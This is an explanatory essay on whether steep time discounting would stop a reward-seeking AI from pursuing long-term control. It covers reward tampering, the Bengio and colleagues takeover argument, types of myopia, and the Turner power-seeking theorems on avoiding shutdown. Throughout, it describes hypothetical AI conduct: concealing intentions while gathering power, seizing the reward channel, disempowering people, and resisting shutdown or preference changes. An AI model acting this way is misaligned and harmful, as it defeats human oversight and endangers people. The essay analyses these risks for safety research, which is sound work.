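# Time discounting as a limit on long-term power seeking by reward-motivated AI

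## The worry about reward-motivated AI and the reply from impatience

Time discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. It is standard in reinforcement learning, where developers score what an AI system does and a training procedure adjusts the system so that it scores higher. Developers intend this score, called the reward, as a stand-in for something they want done, such as a correct answer or a tidy office. Some researchers worry that such training could produce a capable AI that values the reward itself, seizes control of whatever produces it, and then stops people from taking that control back. One reply is that if the AI gives little weight to later reward, it has little to gain from holding that control for years.

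### Reward, return and the discount factor

In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent acts on its environment in steps. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, picks an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule it follows to choose actions based on what it observes, and training changes this policy. Designers choose how much happens in a step. A robot's step might last a tenth of a second, while a language model's might be one token (a word or a piece of one) or a whole reply.

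In textbooks, an episode is one run of a task that comes to an end, such as a game or a conversation with a chatbot, after which the next run starts afresh. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research on AIs that care about doing well in training, gives a slightly different definition that works better for language models. It defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which need not match one conversation. If developers train a model to check its own work and reward the checking separately, the work and the checking are two episodes. If many conversations contribute to one shared score, they form a single episode.

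An action can pay off late, so the agent needs some way to compare reward now with reward later. The return does this. Write r₀ for the reward at the present step, r₁ for the reward at the next, and so on. Then the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward k steps away counts γᵏ times as much as the same reward now. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99 and reaching a goal pays 1. The goal is worth 0.86 if the agent gets there in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent does better to hurry. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. At γ = 1 every reward counts in full, which is fine when the episode has an end but can make the sum infinite when it has none.

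An endless future has a limited value to a discounting agent if there is a largest reward it can receive in one step. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The return is W = 1 + γ + γ² + …, and multiplying by γ gives the same sum without its first term, so γW = W − 1 and W = 1/(1−γ). If the reward at each step is R instead of 1, the return is R/(1−γ), as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) also shows. When R is the largest possible reward per step, no future can be worth more than R/(1−γ) to the agent.

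| γ | Total weight, 1/(1−γ) | Steps until the weight halves | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | about 7 | about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 69 | about 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 693 | about 0.37 |

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a rule of thumb that the discounted rewards left after that many steps are very small. This rule is rough: the share of the total weight beyond step N is γᴺ, so when γ = 0.99, more than a third of the weight lies beyond the effective horizon of 100 steps. The share falls to one per cent only after about 460 steps.

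Discounting also applies per time step, regardless of how long a step lasts. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* notes that with γ = 0.95 and steps of a tenth of a second, an agent looks about two seconds ahead. If each step lasts a day, the same γ gives twenty days. We therefore can't tell from γ alone whether an agent is impatient in any sense that matters to the people around it. The overview also interprets γ as a belief about survival, where the agent acts as if the interaction had a 1−γ chance of ending at every step. An agent might also have a short horizon without a small γ, if it gives full weight to reward within its episode and none to anything after it.

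### How wanting reward could lead to wanting control

The worry is older than today's language models, and its usual name, wireheading, comes from brain experiments. In 1954 researchers put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats, and the rats pressed the button that delivered the current until they forgot to eat and sleep. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to a cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for an office free of messes, it might switch off its own vision so that it finds none.

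*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between exploiting a badly written scoring rule without changing it and interfering with the process that produces the score. Only the second is reward tampering. It targets the reward channel, which includes the graders, the sensors, the code, the stored number and the people who run them all. The paper counts tampering as an instrumental goal, a means to reward, when the agent is able to tamper and doing so raises the reward it observes. Neither condition depends on what the designers intended the reward to measure.

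*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that reward tampering could lead to an AI takeover. It starts with the analogy of a bear cub that a trainer teaches to do tricks by rewarding it with fish. Once grown, the grizzly works out that it can take the fish from the trainer's hand without doing the tricks. An AI's reward is a number in computer memory. A simple agent links high reward with satisfying human requests, but one that understands how its own training works could notice that every past success also involved a high value being written to a particular memory location. If it could write to that location itself, it could get the maximum reward at every step, even when it doesn't know how to do what people ask.

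People might notice the tampering and switch the AI off. This possibility is central to Bengio and colleagues' argument. They describe training as maximising the sum of expected rewards "from now to the end of times", so the policy that earns the most reward includes making sure that nobody ever ends the tampering. The AI's computer will also need electricity and spare parts for as long as the rewards continue, and securing those could mean controlling much of the economy.

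Two predictions about behaviour follow. First, the AI would wait to tamper until it had a workable takeover plan, because getting caught early would lose it everything. In the meantime it would hide its intentions and gather power, and it might earn ordinary reward only as cover. Second, once it succeeded, it would want the success to last, and Bengio and colleagues think this could give it a reason to disempower or eliminate the people who might undo it. They rely on a formal argument by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne that, under certain assumptions, tampering is the optimal policy for long-term reward.

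### The reply, premise by premise

Both predictions depend on the AI caring about reward far in the future. The reply from impatience removes that assumption. It runs:

1. The AI values only reward.
2. It gives later reward little or no weight.
3. Long-term control of the reward channel pays mainly in later reward, and it costs something now.
4. Nothing within the AI's short horizon calls for lasting control.

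So the AI has little reason to seek lasting control.

The strength of the reply from impatience depends on the agent's discount factor, γ, which nobody sets directly for a trained AI. Suppose the maximum reward per step is 1, and a takeover plan needs 1,000 steps of preparation that earn nothing, then yields the maximum reward at every step forever. The plan's present value is γ¹⁰⁰⁰/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, this is about 0.004, so the agent would pass up the plan for an immediate reward of 0.01. With γ = 0.999, it is about 368.

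Redwood Research thinks an AI that values only reward is plausible because its goal is simple and applies in every training task. The main alternative is a schemer, an AI that pursues reward in training as a means to some long-term end. A schemer needs extra reasoning about why reward is worth pursuing, and it might lose that reasoning if it is never useful in training. Redwood Research also reports signs of reward-seeking in some existing models. But the essay calls the outcome far from certain and expects real motivations to be mixed, which is a problem for premise 1's claim that the AI values only reward. An AI that mostly wants reward now but also has a faint wish for long-term power could act on that wish whenever it can do so without sacrificing much reward. Impatience doesn't do much to prevent this and may make it more likely, because a desire for immediate reward gives the AI no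 reason to avoid getting caught much later.

Premise 2, on the weight of later reward, gets some support from how people set up training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the usual kinds of task: those that last a fixed number of steps, those that end at a terminal state, endless ones with discounting, and endless ones that score the long-run average. Only the last kind gives substantial weight to reward in the indefinite future. According to Redwood Research, developers usually train language models with a single reward at the end of the episode, so Bengio and colleagues' description of the training objective does not fit the common case. However, a trained model may not value exactly what its training scored. Redwood Research also doubts that short-term goals would survive much reflection by the AI. A goal such as "maximise current reward" gives the AI no reason to preserve that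 goal for the future, whereas a long-term goal does, so long-term goals might replace short-term ones over time.

An experiment that Redwood Research calls an honest test could check both premises at once. Developers truthfully offer an AI full control of its own weights and training process inside an isolated container, and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that cares only about the current episode should accept, even if it knows that it then won't be deployed, while an AI with longer-term aims should decline so that its aims stay hidden. The test's weakness is that the AI may suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train against what it did.

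Premise 3 combines a claim about taking the channel with a claim about guarding it, and the work of Everitt and colleagues helps to separate the two. They assume episodes of finite length, and their diagrams have only three steps, yet the incentive to tamper still appears. Tampering can therefore bring reward immediately. An impatient AI lacks a reason to spend effort on making the tampering permanent, and most of what Bengio and colleagues describe (the waiting, the deception, the control of power supplies and spare parts) is effort of that sort, made well before the reward arrives. The premise looks sound for such plans. It is weaker where the quickest way to take the channel for an hour also keeps it for good, because permanence then requires no extra effort.

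Whether anything within a short horizon calls for lasting control (premise 4) depends heavily on how long the AI takes its episode to be. If it receives its reward after building one piece of software, it probably cannot irreversibly disempower anybody before then. Redwood Research considers takeover a much more plausible way to score well if the AI treats an entire deployment as one episode. The AI might also count a reward assigned to today's episode a year later as part of that episode's reward. If it expected future AIs to take over and retroactively reward their helpers, it would then have a short-term reason to help. Redwood Research rightly describes this scenario as speculative, but even a very short episode does not protect against it.

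### Not seeking lasting power is different from being safe

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion covers only one motive for one kind of act, so a person could accept it and still refuse to give such an AI access to anything important.

Discounting shrinks later penalties just as it shrinks later rewards. Suppose an AI with γ = 0.99 can give itself the maximum reward from now on, but its operators will discover this and shut it down for good in 1,000 steps. It would lose every reward after that point, and the present value of the loss is again about 0.004. The patient AI that Bengio and colleagues describe holds back because it fears being shut down, but the impatient one has almost no reason to. Redwood Research therefore expects that an AI of this type might not care much about getting caught, at least until developers have trained against attempts they have seen. The current episode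 is also its only chance to take the reward. Its own values would give it no reason to avoid damage that comes after its horizon ends, so briefly seizing the reward channel could do lasting harm even if the AI does not want lasting control.

Bengio and colleagues list a short planning horizon among the ways to make an agent less able to form complex and dangerous plans. They mean a limit on the AI's ability to plan far ahead. An impatient AI, by contrast, may be able to plan a decade ahead but have no reason to. It would still have that ability if its values changed or somebody gave it a reason.

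Impatience has one safety benefit, which is that an AI that grabs reward at the first opportunity reveals its motivation early, probably while it is still too weak to do the worst things. Redwood Research counts this as an advantage but notes that developers could waste it by using the AI anyway because its labour is valuable, or by training against the visible grabs until they stop. Such training could remove the AI's tendency to grab reward, or it could only teach the AI to wait.

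## Kinds of short time horizon

The argument that impatience would limit power seeking assumes an AI that gives later reward little or no weight, which could happen in at least four ways. The AI could discount steeply at a constant rate. It could discount hyperbolically, steeply over short delays and gently over long ones. It could care about all the reward in its episode and none after that. Or it could choose each action only for the reward that training credits to that action. Researchers call all four myopia, but the four kinds give very different weights to reward a thousand steps away. They also differ in what the AI would do if it could edit its own preferences.

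### Four ways to give later reward little weight

An exponential discounter weights later reward by powers of γ, so each additional step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same fraction. With γ = 0.9, delaying a reward by one step reduces its value by a tenth, whether the delay is from now to the next step or from step 1,000 to step 1,001.

A hyperbolic discounter values a reward of size A that arrives after D steps at

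V = A/(1+kD)

where k is a positive number that measures impatience (here it doesn't count steps). Take k = 1/9. A reward at the next step keeps 0.9 of its value, just as it would with γ = 0.9. But the loss per step shrinks as the delay grows, and between steps 1,000 and 1,001 it is only about a tenth of one per cent.

An agent that cares only about reward in its episode, and doesn't discount within it, is episode-bounded.

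The fourth kind comes from the way training assigns credit. Basic policy-gradient training reinforces each action in proportion to the return from that action onwards, so a model might come to care about exactly that return. Redwood Research calls such a model a return-on-the-action seeker. When it chooses an action, it pursues that action's return and cares about later actions only as far as they affect that return.

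| Kind of horizon | Weight 1 step away | 10 steps away | 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 | about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1/9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | about 0.009 |
| Episode-bounded, 100 steps left | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Return on the action, γ = 0.9, 100 steps left | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Return on the action, each action scored separately | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Return-on-the-action seeking has two rows because its weights depend on how training computes the return. If training gives one undiscounted reward at the end of the episode, as is usual for language models, every action has that reward as its return, and the model behaves just like an episode-bounded agent. If rewards arrive at several steps and training discounts them exponentially, the incentives for different actions still don't conflict. The return at step t is Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁, so the future part of the present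 action's return is the next action's return multiplied by γ. The model therefore loses nothing at the present step if it goes on to choose the next action for that action's own return. Conflicts can appear in more complicated set-ups. For instance, some training algorithms cap how much one update can change the probability of any single action, and Redwood Research thinks this could make the incentives for different actions conflict slightly. It suggests that return-on-the-action seekers might be safer than episode-bounded ones, because a model could hardly take over anything with a single action, and that some training methods that reward single actions could help to produce them.

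Hyperbolic discounting is the odd one out for the reply. A weight of 0.009 is small, but the weights beyond it fall so slowly that their sum has no limit. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, single out hyperbolic discounting for this among the commonly used rules. Take the earlier takeover plan, with its 1,000 unpaid steps of preparation, but let the maximum reward of 1 per step last for only 10,000 steps. To the exponential discounter in the table, the plan is worth about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁵. To the hyperbolic discounter it is worth about 21.5, roughly three times as much as ten steps of maximum reward starting now. If the reward went on forever, the plan would be infinitely valuable. (Lattimore and Hutter mention a repair, which is to raise 1+kD to a power slightly above 1. This makes the sum finite but leaves a lot of weight on the far future.)

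These two agents make the same trade between now and the next step, but only the hyperbolic discounter would take a plan for long-term control seriously. A discount rate measured in a language model over short delays therefore may not hold over long ones. It is less clear whether the hyperbolic discounter would carry out such a plan, because it has trouble sticking to plans.

### What counts as the episode

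An episode-bounded agent's horizon depends on where its episode ends, which developers may not know. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AIs might perform well in training in order to gain power later, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is much like the textbook one, a stretch of activity that developers find natural to treat as a unit and reward at the end. The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training directly penalises the model for ignoring consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no update to the model can depend on anything that happens after 1 July, so the incentivized episode can last at most six months and could be much shorter.

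The episode that developers define can be shorter than the incentivized episode. Suppose an agent chooses each day between taking a reward of 1 for itself and giving a reward of 10 to the next day's agent, and the developers call each day an episode. If training still pushes the agent to give the 10 to the next day's agent, the incentivized episode is longer than a day.

Krueger and colleagues ran this kind of test on simple agents in 2020, and Carlsmith reports the results. Agents trained with policy gradients learned to take the reward for themselves. Under some settings, however, some agents trained with Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action brings, learned to give it away. Carlsmith shows the behaviour of five such Q-learning agents. Three learned to take the reward, and two gave it away almost 90 per cent of the time, even though the algorithm ignored reward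 from later days.

Selection on top of ordinary training can have a similar effect. Carlsmith imagines developers who train 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keep whichever does best in the last game. An agent that could sacrifice the early games to do better in the last one would have an advantage, even though each game looks like a separate episode. He thinks this pressure may be much weaker than the pressure from training updates. Training a language model to predict text encourages it to do computation now that will help with later tokens, so anyone who treated each token as an episode would underestimate how far ahead training pushes the model to look.

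This matters for the reply because a developer might reason that an AI has no interest in the next conversation since each conversation is its own episode. That inference works only if each conversation is also a whole incentivized episode, and Carlsmith recommends looking closely at the training process and running experiments to find out how long the incentivized episode is. If it were a month, an AI that wanted reward on the episode would have a reason to support seizing the reward process whenever this would get it more reward within the month. Training with month-long episodes would still put no direct pressure on the AI to care about the next century.

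### Short-term training and short-term reasoning

Even a correct measurement of the incentivized episode only describes the training. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on whether agents with short horizons would be safe, distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition and argues that the training may not be enough to produce the cognition. (It describes its most extreme agents as having a discount rate of zero, by which it means γ = 0, so that no later reward counts. An economist would read a discount rate of zero as perfect patience.)

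Suppose a company wants an AI to raise its profits over the next year. Waiting a year to give each reward would make training far too slow, so a manager could instead judge whether what the AI did today will help profits over the year, and give the reward immediately. Carlsmith discusses this kind of training. The reward arrives quickly, but to earn it the AI needs to think about the year ahead, or at least about what the manager believes about the year ahead. The AI might end up caring about profits a year from now, or only about the manager's judgment today.

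How soon training gives reward, how far ahead the model reasons, and how far ahead it cares are three different things. The reply from impatience is about the third. Even an agent with γ = 0 might reason decades ahead if this helped it get reward in the current step. A model could also lack any interest in the future without discounting anything. Carlsmith's example is a model that wants its answer to be honest and doesn't care what happens as a result. Its goal concerns only the answer and makes no reference to time or episodes.

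Behaviour alone doesn't always show which goal a model has. *Open Problems with Myopia* proposes a test with a button that gives a reward of 1 in this episode and -10 in the next. An agent that wants reward only in the current episode should press it. An agent that refrains might be patient, but it might instead have the short-term goal of not pressing buttons. The essay points out that every sequence of actions is consistent with some short-term goal.

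### Steps, calendar time and moving windows

The delays so far have been measured in steps, and a trained model might also represent delay in steps. Carlsmith suggests that the most natural unit of time for a model during training may be simulated time-steps, tokens, or forward passes (single runs of the network). Time measured this way, which he calls model time, can differ greatly from calendar time, since training might stop and restart, a simulation might run at different speeds, or a user might take a week to reply.

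One of Carlsmith's examples is an assistant that learns to finish tasks within 100 clicks or keystrokes because that was its budget in training. Those 100 actions might take a minute on a fast computer, or months if someone has to approve each one. Training doesn't determine whether the assistant will go by actions or calendar time once deployed. Carlsmith thinks this makes models more likely to form goals that outlast the episode, because a goal confined to the episode would have to stop at a particular point in calendar time.

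Whether an impatient AI discounts per step or by calendar time also affects which rewards it would wait for. An AI that discounts per step does not discount for time it spends switched off. If it expected its operators to suspend it today and restart it in ten years with a large reward at the first step, it would value that reward almost as much as one now, while an AI that discounts by calendar time would discount it for all ten years. However, running the calendar-discounting AI ten times faster would let it plan and take ten times as many actions within the same horizon in days.

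A horizon can also end at a fixed time or move forward with the agent. Lattimore and Hutter call these cases a fixed lifetime and a constant horizon. An agent with a fixed lifetime of 1,000 steps cares about reward only until step 1,000. An agent with a constant horizon of 1,000 steps always cares about reward over the next 1,000 steps. Suppose each agent could seize its reward channel after 500 steps of work. At step 900, the fixed-lifetime agent has no reason to start, because it would finish after step 1,000, while the constant-horizon agent has as much reason to start as it did at step 1.

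### Which kinds are consistent over time

An agent is time-consistent if it doesn't change its plans merely because time has passed. A constant-horizon agent can be badly time-inconsistent. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect only one reward, which is worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that only looks at the present step and the next one will plan to wait one step and take 2/3. At the second step, it sees that it could get 3/4 at the third, and waits again. It always plans to collect at the next step, so it never collects anything. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 would wait until the third step and take 3/4.

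This would be a strange protection against takeover, since the AI would always be about to seize the reward channel. It would also be unreliable, because it works only if the rewards for waiting keep rising in just the right way. Lattimore and Hutter observe that game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead and rarely have serious trouble of this kind, presumably because few games have such rewards. A fixed lifetime avoids the problem altogether, and *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives its agents one for this reason.

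*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955), an economics paper on how people plan their spending, distinguishes caring about a date from caring about how far away it is. Someone might look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, and that reason will be just as good when the day is near. If they care less about the champagne only because it is months away, they will care more as the day approaches.

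If a reward's weight depends only on how many steps away it is, only exponential discounting keeps plans stable. A choice between two later rewards depends on the ratio of their weights, so that ratio must stay the same as both rewards come closer. The weight at D+1 steps must therefore be the same fraction, γ, of the weight at D steps for every D. In Strotz's example, someone decides in 1956 how to divide their consumption between 1957 and 1958. They will stick to the decision in 1957 if the two years still have the same relative importance to them, which a constant discount rate guarantees.

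Lattimore and Hutter extend this result to agents whose discounting changes with age. They prove that such an agent is consistent exactly when its weights at each later time are its original weights multiplied by some constant. They also show that small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors, can do only a little damage. This supports applying the theory to trained networks, which are unlikely to follow any formula exactly.

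Hyperbolic discounting fails the test when the curve restarts at every step. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they prefer $100 immediately to $110 the next day. We can see this in the formula by offering the two discounters from the table above a choice between a reward of 8 and a reward of 10 five steps later.

| Steps until the 8 arrives | Hyperbolic value of the 8 | Hyperbolic value of the 10 | Exponential value of the 8 | Exponential value of the 10 |
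|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.48 | 2.65 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| 11 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 2.51 | 1.85 |
| 0 | 8.00 | 6.43 | 8.00 | 5.90 |

Twenty steps ahead, the hyperbolic discounter plans to wait for the 10. With 11 steps to go it is indifferent, and after that it prefers the 8. The exponential discounter prefers the 8 throughout, because it always values the 10 at about 74 per cent as much as the 8. With a higher γ it might prefer the 10, but that preference would also stay the same throughout.

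Twenty steps ahead, the hyperbolic discounter would therefore give up as much as 0.16 of discounted value, the difference between 2.65 and 2.48 before rounding, for a device that stopped it from taking the 8. The exponential discounter would give up nothing, because it expects its later self to do what it wants now. Strotz, whose paper opens with Odysseus asking his crew to tie him up, calls this strategy precommitment. An agent can precommit by removing the later choice or by arranging a penalty for its later self. If it can do neither, it can look for the best plan among those it will actually follow. If it doesn't notice that its preferences will change, it will keep making plans and abandoning them.

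Agents that do notice can treat their future selves as opponents in a game. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can choose an option guaranteed to be worth 8, or one that will be worth 9 only if its later self cooperates. The later self would rather take an early reward, which would leave the present self with 5. Unless the agent can bind its later self, it should take the 8. Similarly, the agent that looked two steps ahead and never collected has a reason to collect now if it predicts that its next self will wait.

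An episode-bounded agent, like a fixed-lifetime agent, is consistent within its episode, but it is inconsistent across episodes because it gives the next episode's reward no weight until that episode begins, and then gives it full weight. If the agent presses the button in every episode, it gains 1 from each press but loses 10 from the previous one, so its total in each episode after the first is −9. If it never pressed the button, its total would be 0. But being the first to stop would not increase the agent's reward in that episode, because the loss it prevents would fall in the next one.

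### An AI that can change its own preferences

An AI with access to its own weights or training might be able to choose how much it will care about the future, which people can rarely do. If it judges such a change by its current preferences, whether it would stay impatient depends on which kind of impatience it has.

An exponential discounter has no reason to alter its discount factor, γ, since its later selves already make the choices it wants. It also has little reason to defend γ. If the maximum reward per step is 1 and γ = 0.9, everything from step 100 onwards is worth at most 0.0003 to it today. It would therefore let somebody rewrite its preferences from that step on, even into patient ones, in exchange for almost any immediate reward.

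A hyperbolic discounter has a reason to edit its discount function. It wants its later selves to trade off future rewards in the ratios it sees today, so it would make them keep measuring delay from today instead of from each new step. By Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, the edited agent is time-consistent. It also becomes more patient as it ages. With k = 1/9, a reward loses half its weight over nine steps of delay before the edit, but over 1,009 steps for the edited agent at step 1,000. An agent that is impatient today could therefore turn itself into one that would put real effort into guarding its reward channel. It may be slow to do so, however, because the edit takes effort now and brings its benefit later, and hyperbolic discounters tend to put off such tasks.

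An agent with a constant horizon would make the opposite change. If it cares about the next 1,000 steps, it wants its later selves to care about those same steps, and not to start caring about steps 1,001 and 1,002 as they come within the horizon. It would therefore give itself a fixed end date, and its horizon would shrink with every step. It doesn't currently care what it will value after that date.

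A return-on-the-action seeker might try to bind itself even within an episode if the returns on its actions conflict, because when choosing an early action it would want its later actions to serve that action's return. If all the actions share one reward, this conflict disappears, and the seeker, like an episode-bounded agent, would not want to change its values before the episode ends or mind what it valued afterwards. This indifference is one way long-term goals could replace short-term ones, an outcome that worries Redwood Research. An AI with a weak preference about next year could write that preference into its future values whenever doing so would not reduce its current reward.

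## Discount rates in the theorems on power seeking

The best-known theorems on power seeking by AI let the discount factor γ vary, so we can check how much of the worry depends on patience. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, prove that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open. Some of their results hold at every γ. Their general result about avoiding shutdown holds only for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, which makes it as patient as an agent can be. The paper changed a lot before its final version in 2021, and some of its clearest results on discounting come from a version of 2020. (It calls γ the discount rate.)

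### Options, POWER and "most reward functions"

The theorems concern finite Markov decision processes, which are environments with a finite number of states where the current state and action determine the probability of each next state. The agent knows how the environment works and always sees which state it is in. Its reward depends only on that state. A policy is optimal if it gets the highest expected return for a given reward function and discount rate γ.

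Turner and colleagues compare an agent's options without fixing a reward function by recording how often each policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. Suppose an agent starts in a hallway and can walk into a kitchen or a garden, where it then stays. The kitchen policy makes one visit to the hallway, γ/(1−γ) discounted visits to the kitchen and none to the garden. Multiplying each state's discounted visits by its reward and adding the results gives the policy's return. The set of visit counts for all policies therefore describes everything the agent could achieve, whatever its reward function.

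POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, measures how well an agent could do from a state on average over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V(s, γ) is the best return the agent can get from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent can no longer affect it. The weights on all later steps add up to γ/(1−γ), so multiplying by (1−γ)/γ turns the remaining return into a weighted average reward per step. This keeps POWER finite as γ approaches 1.

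Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent with only one possible future then has a POWER of 1/2 at every γ, because it has no choice over which rewards it gets. This is the lowest possible value, so even an agent in a permanent shutdown state has it. If the agent can move immediately to any of n states and stay there, it picks the highest of n random rewards, and its POWER is n/(n+1).

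The final version of the paper defines "most reward functions" by considering every way to rearrange a reward function's rewards among the states. Action a is optimal for "most" reward functions compared with action b if, for every reward function, at least as many rearrangements make only a optimal as make only b optimal, out of the two. Rearrangements that make both optimal count for neither. Since the two counts can be equal, "most" doesn't require a majority. The 2020 version draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution and asks which action is more likely to be optimal. Both methods treat all states alike before the rewards are known.

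### Results that hold at every γ

In an example from the final version, an agent can enter a room on its left, enter a room on its right, or shut down permanently. Each room has an entrance, which the agent passes through, and two further states. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either of these two states or move between them. The left-hand room is the same, except that the agent can't stay in one of the two states.

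Everything the agent can do on the left therefore has an exact counterpart on the right, with the same timing. If a reward function favours going left, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives one that favours going right. So at least as many rearrangements favour the right, and since the timing matches, this is true at every γ. Proposition 6.9 of the final version generalises the argument. If the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, and the agent can't reach those states in any other way, the first action tends to be optimal and tends to lead to more POWER.

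The exact-copy condition is strict, and shutdown often fails to meet it. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) describes the two-room environment and concludes that shutting down comes last at every γ. But an agent that shuts down is in its final state from the next step onwards, while an agent that enters a room must first spend a step at the entrance, and relabelling the states cannot remove that difference.

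We can check this with a reward function that gives 0 to one of the environment's eight states, counting the starting point, and 1 to the other seven. If the 0 is on the shutdown state, going left is better than shutting down. If it is on the left-hand entrance, or on the one left-hand state where the agent can stay, shutting down is better. Anywhere else, the two are equally good. So at every γ strictly between 0 and 1, more rearrangements of this reward function favour shutdown (two) than the left-hand room (one).

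### Avoiding shutdown when only the long run counts

Under long-run average reward, passing through the entrance has no effect, because a single step makes no difference to an average over an endless future. The count above therefore becomes one placement for each side. Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 of the final version rely on the fact that average reward depends only on where the agent ends up, not on its route. Both concern agents that maximise average reward, the case that Turner and colleagues label γ = 1.

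The theorem shows that these agents tend to end up in whichever part of the environment offers more long-run patterns of behaviour, such as staying in one state or cycling among several. The corollary applies this to a single state that the agent can never leave. As long as the agent could also end up staying somewhere else, most reward functions don't make the inescapable state its best destination. Shutdown is often represented as a state of this kind, so the corollary implies that these agents tend to avoid it.

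The 2020 version gives the example of a grid of eleven states, one of which represents shutdown. The agent can stay in any of them. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so a sufficiently patient agent avoids shutdown for 10/11 of reward functions. Turner and colleagues add that this fraction would be the same if the agent had to act to prevent shutdown, "no matter how complex the preventative action". That is true only because the time the action takes doesn't affect what a sufficiently patient agent chooses.

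Some of the results at γ = 1 also hold for agents that discount slightly. POWER changes continuously with γ, so if one state has strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it still has more when γ is close enough to 1. The final version extends only the POWER result in this way and leaves the corresponding result about optimal behaviour to future work. The 2020 version claims the extension for optimal behaviour too, but only when every state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Neither version gives a general threshold for how close γ must be to 1, because the threshold depends on the environment.

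| Claim in the final version | Where it holds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An action tends to be optimal if its options contain a copy of another action's options | Every γ | Proved |
| States with more long-run options tend to have more POWER | γ = 1 and, where the difference is strict, γ close enough to 1 | Proved |
| Optimal policies tend not to end up in any one state, such as shutdown | Average reward | Proved |
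| Optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense | γ close to 1 | Conjecture |

The bottom row comes closest to describing the feared AI takeover, but it is a conjecture about patient agents. The theorems are therefore compatible with the argument that impatient agents would not seek long-term power. They don't prove that argument, because a result could hold at low γ even if nobody has shown that it does.

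### What waiting does to POWER

The 2020 version has an exact formula for the effect of delay. Suppose an agent has to pass through ℓ steps without any choice before it reaches a state where it can choose. Its POWER at the start is

(1−γ^ℓ) × E[X] + γ^ℓ × POWER on arrival

where E[X] is the average reward of a state. During the wait the agent takes whatever it gets, which is average on average, and only the steps after the wait benefit from its choice. With steep discounting, almost all the weight falls on the wait.

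Turner and colleagues compare a state that immediately offers two places to stay with a state that offers three after a one-step wait. With uniform rewards, the two immediate options give a POWER of 2/3. Three immediate options would give 3/4, but the wait reduces this to (1−γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4. The delayed state therefore has the higher POWER only if γ is greater than 2/3.

With a wait of ℓ steps, the condition becomes γ^ℓ > 2/3, so γ must exceed about 0.96 for a wait of 10 steps, 0.996 for 100 and 0.9996 for 1,000. Adding more options at the end of the wait lowers the threshold only slightly. Even with enough options to make the agent almost sure of finding the maximum reward, γ would have to exceed about 0.9989 to make a 1,000-step wait preferable to two immediate options. For an agent with γ = 0.99, unlimited options 1,000 steps away give a POWER of about 0.50002, hardly more than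 that of shutdown.

The formula assumes that the waiting steps give as much reward as any others, but they could easily give less. In another example from the 2020 version, an agent can move to a state with reward r and stay there, or pass through a state with reward 0 to one with reward 1 and stay there. The nearer state is worth rγ/(1−γ) and the farther one γ²/(1−γ), so the agent chooses the nearer state whenever r is greater than γ. If r is 0.995, the agent chooses the nearer state at γ = 0.99 and the farther one at γ = 0.999. For any γ below 1, however close, there are reward functions for which a slightly higher γ would change the best action.

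The same reasoning shows how much the result about shutdown depends on patience. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown now, or do 100 steps of preventative work and then stay in whichever of ten other states has the highest reward. Let the rewards of the shutdown state and the ten others be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of the ten rewards averages 10/11. If the working steps have zero reward, avoiding shutdown is optimal when γ¹⁰⁰ times this highest reward exceeds the shutdown state's reward, which happens for γ¹⁰⁰ × 10/11 of reward functions. If each working step instead has its own random reward, the fraction is (1−γ¹⁰⁰)/2 + γ¹⁰⁰ × 10/11.

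| γ | Avoiding shutdown is optimal if the work pays nothing | Avoiding shutdown is optimal if the work pays random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.002% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 33% | 65% |
| 0.999 | 82% | 87% |
| Approaching 1 | 91% | 91% |

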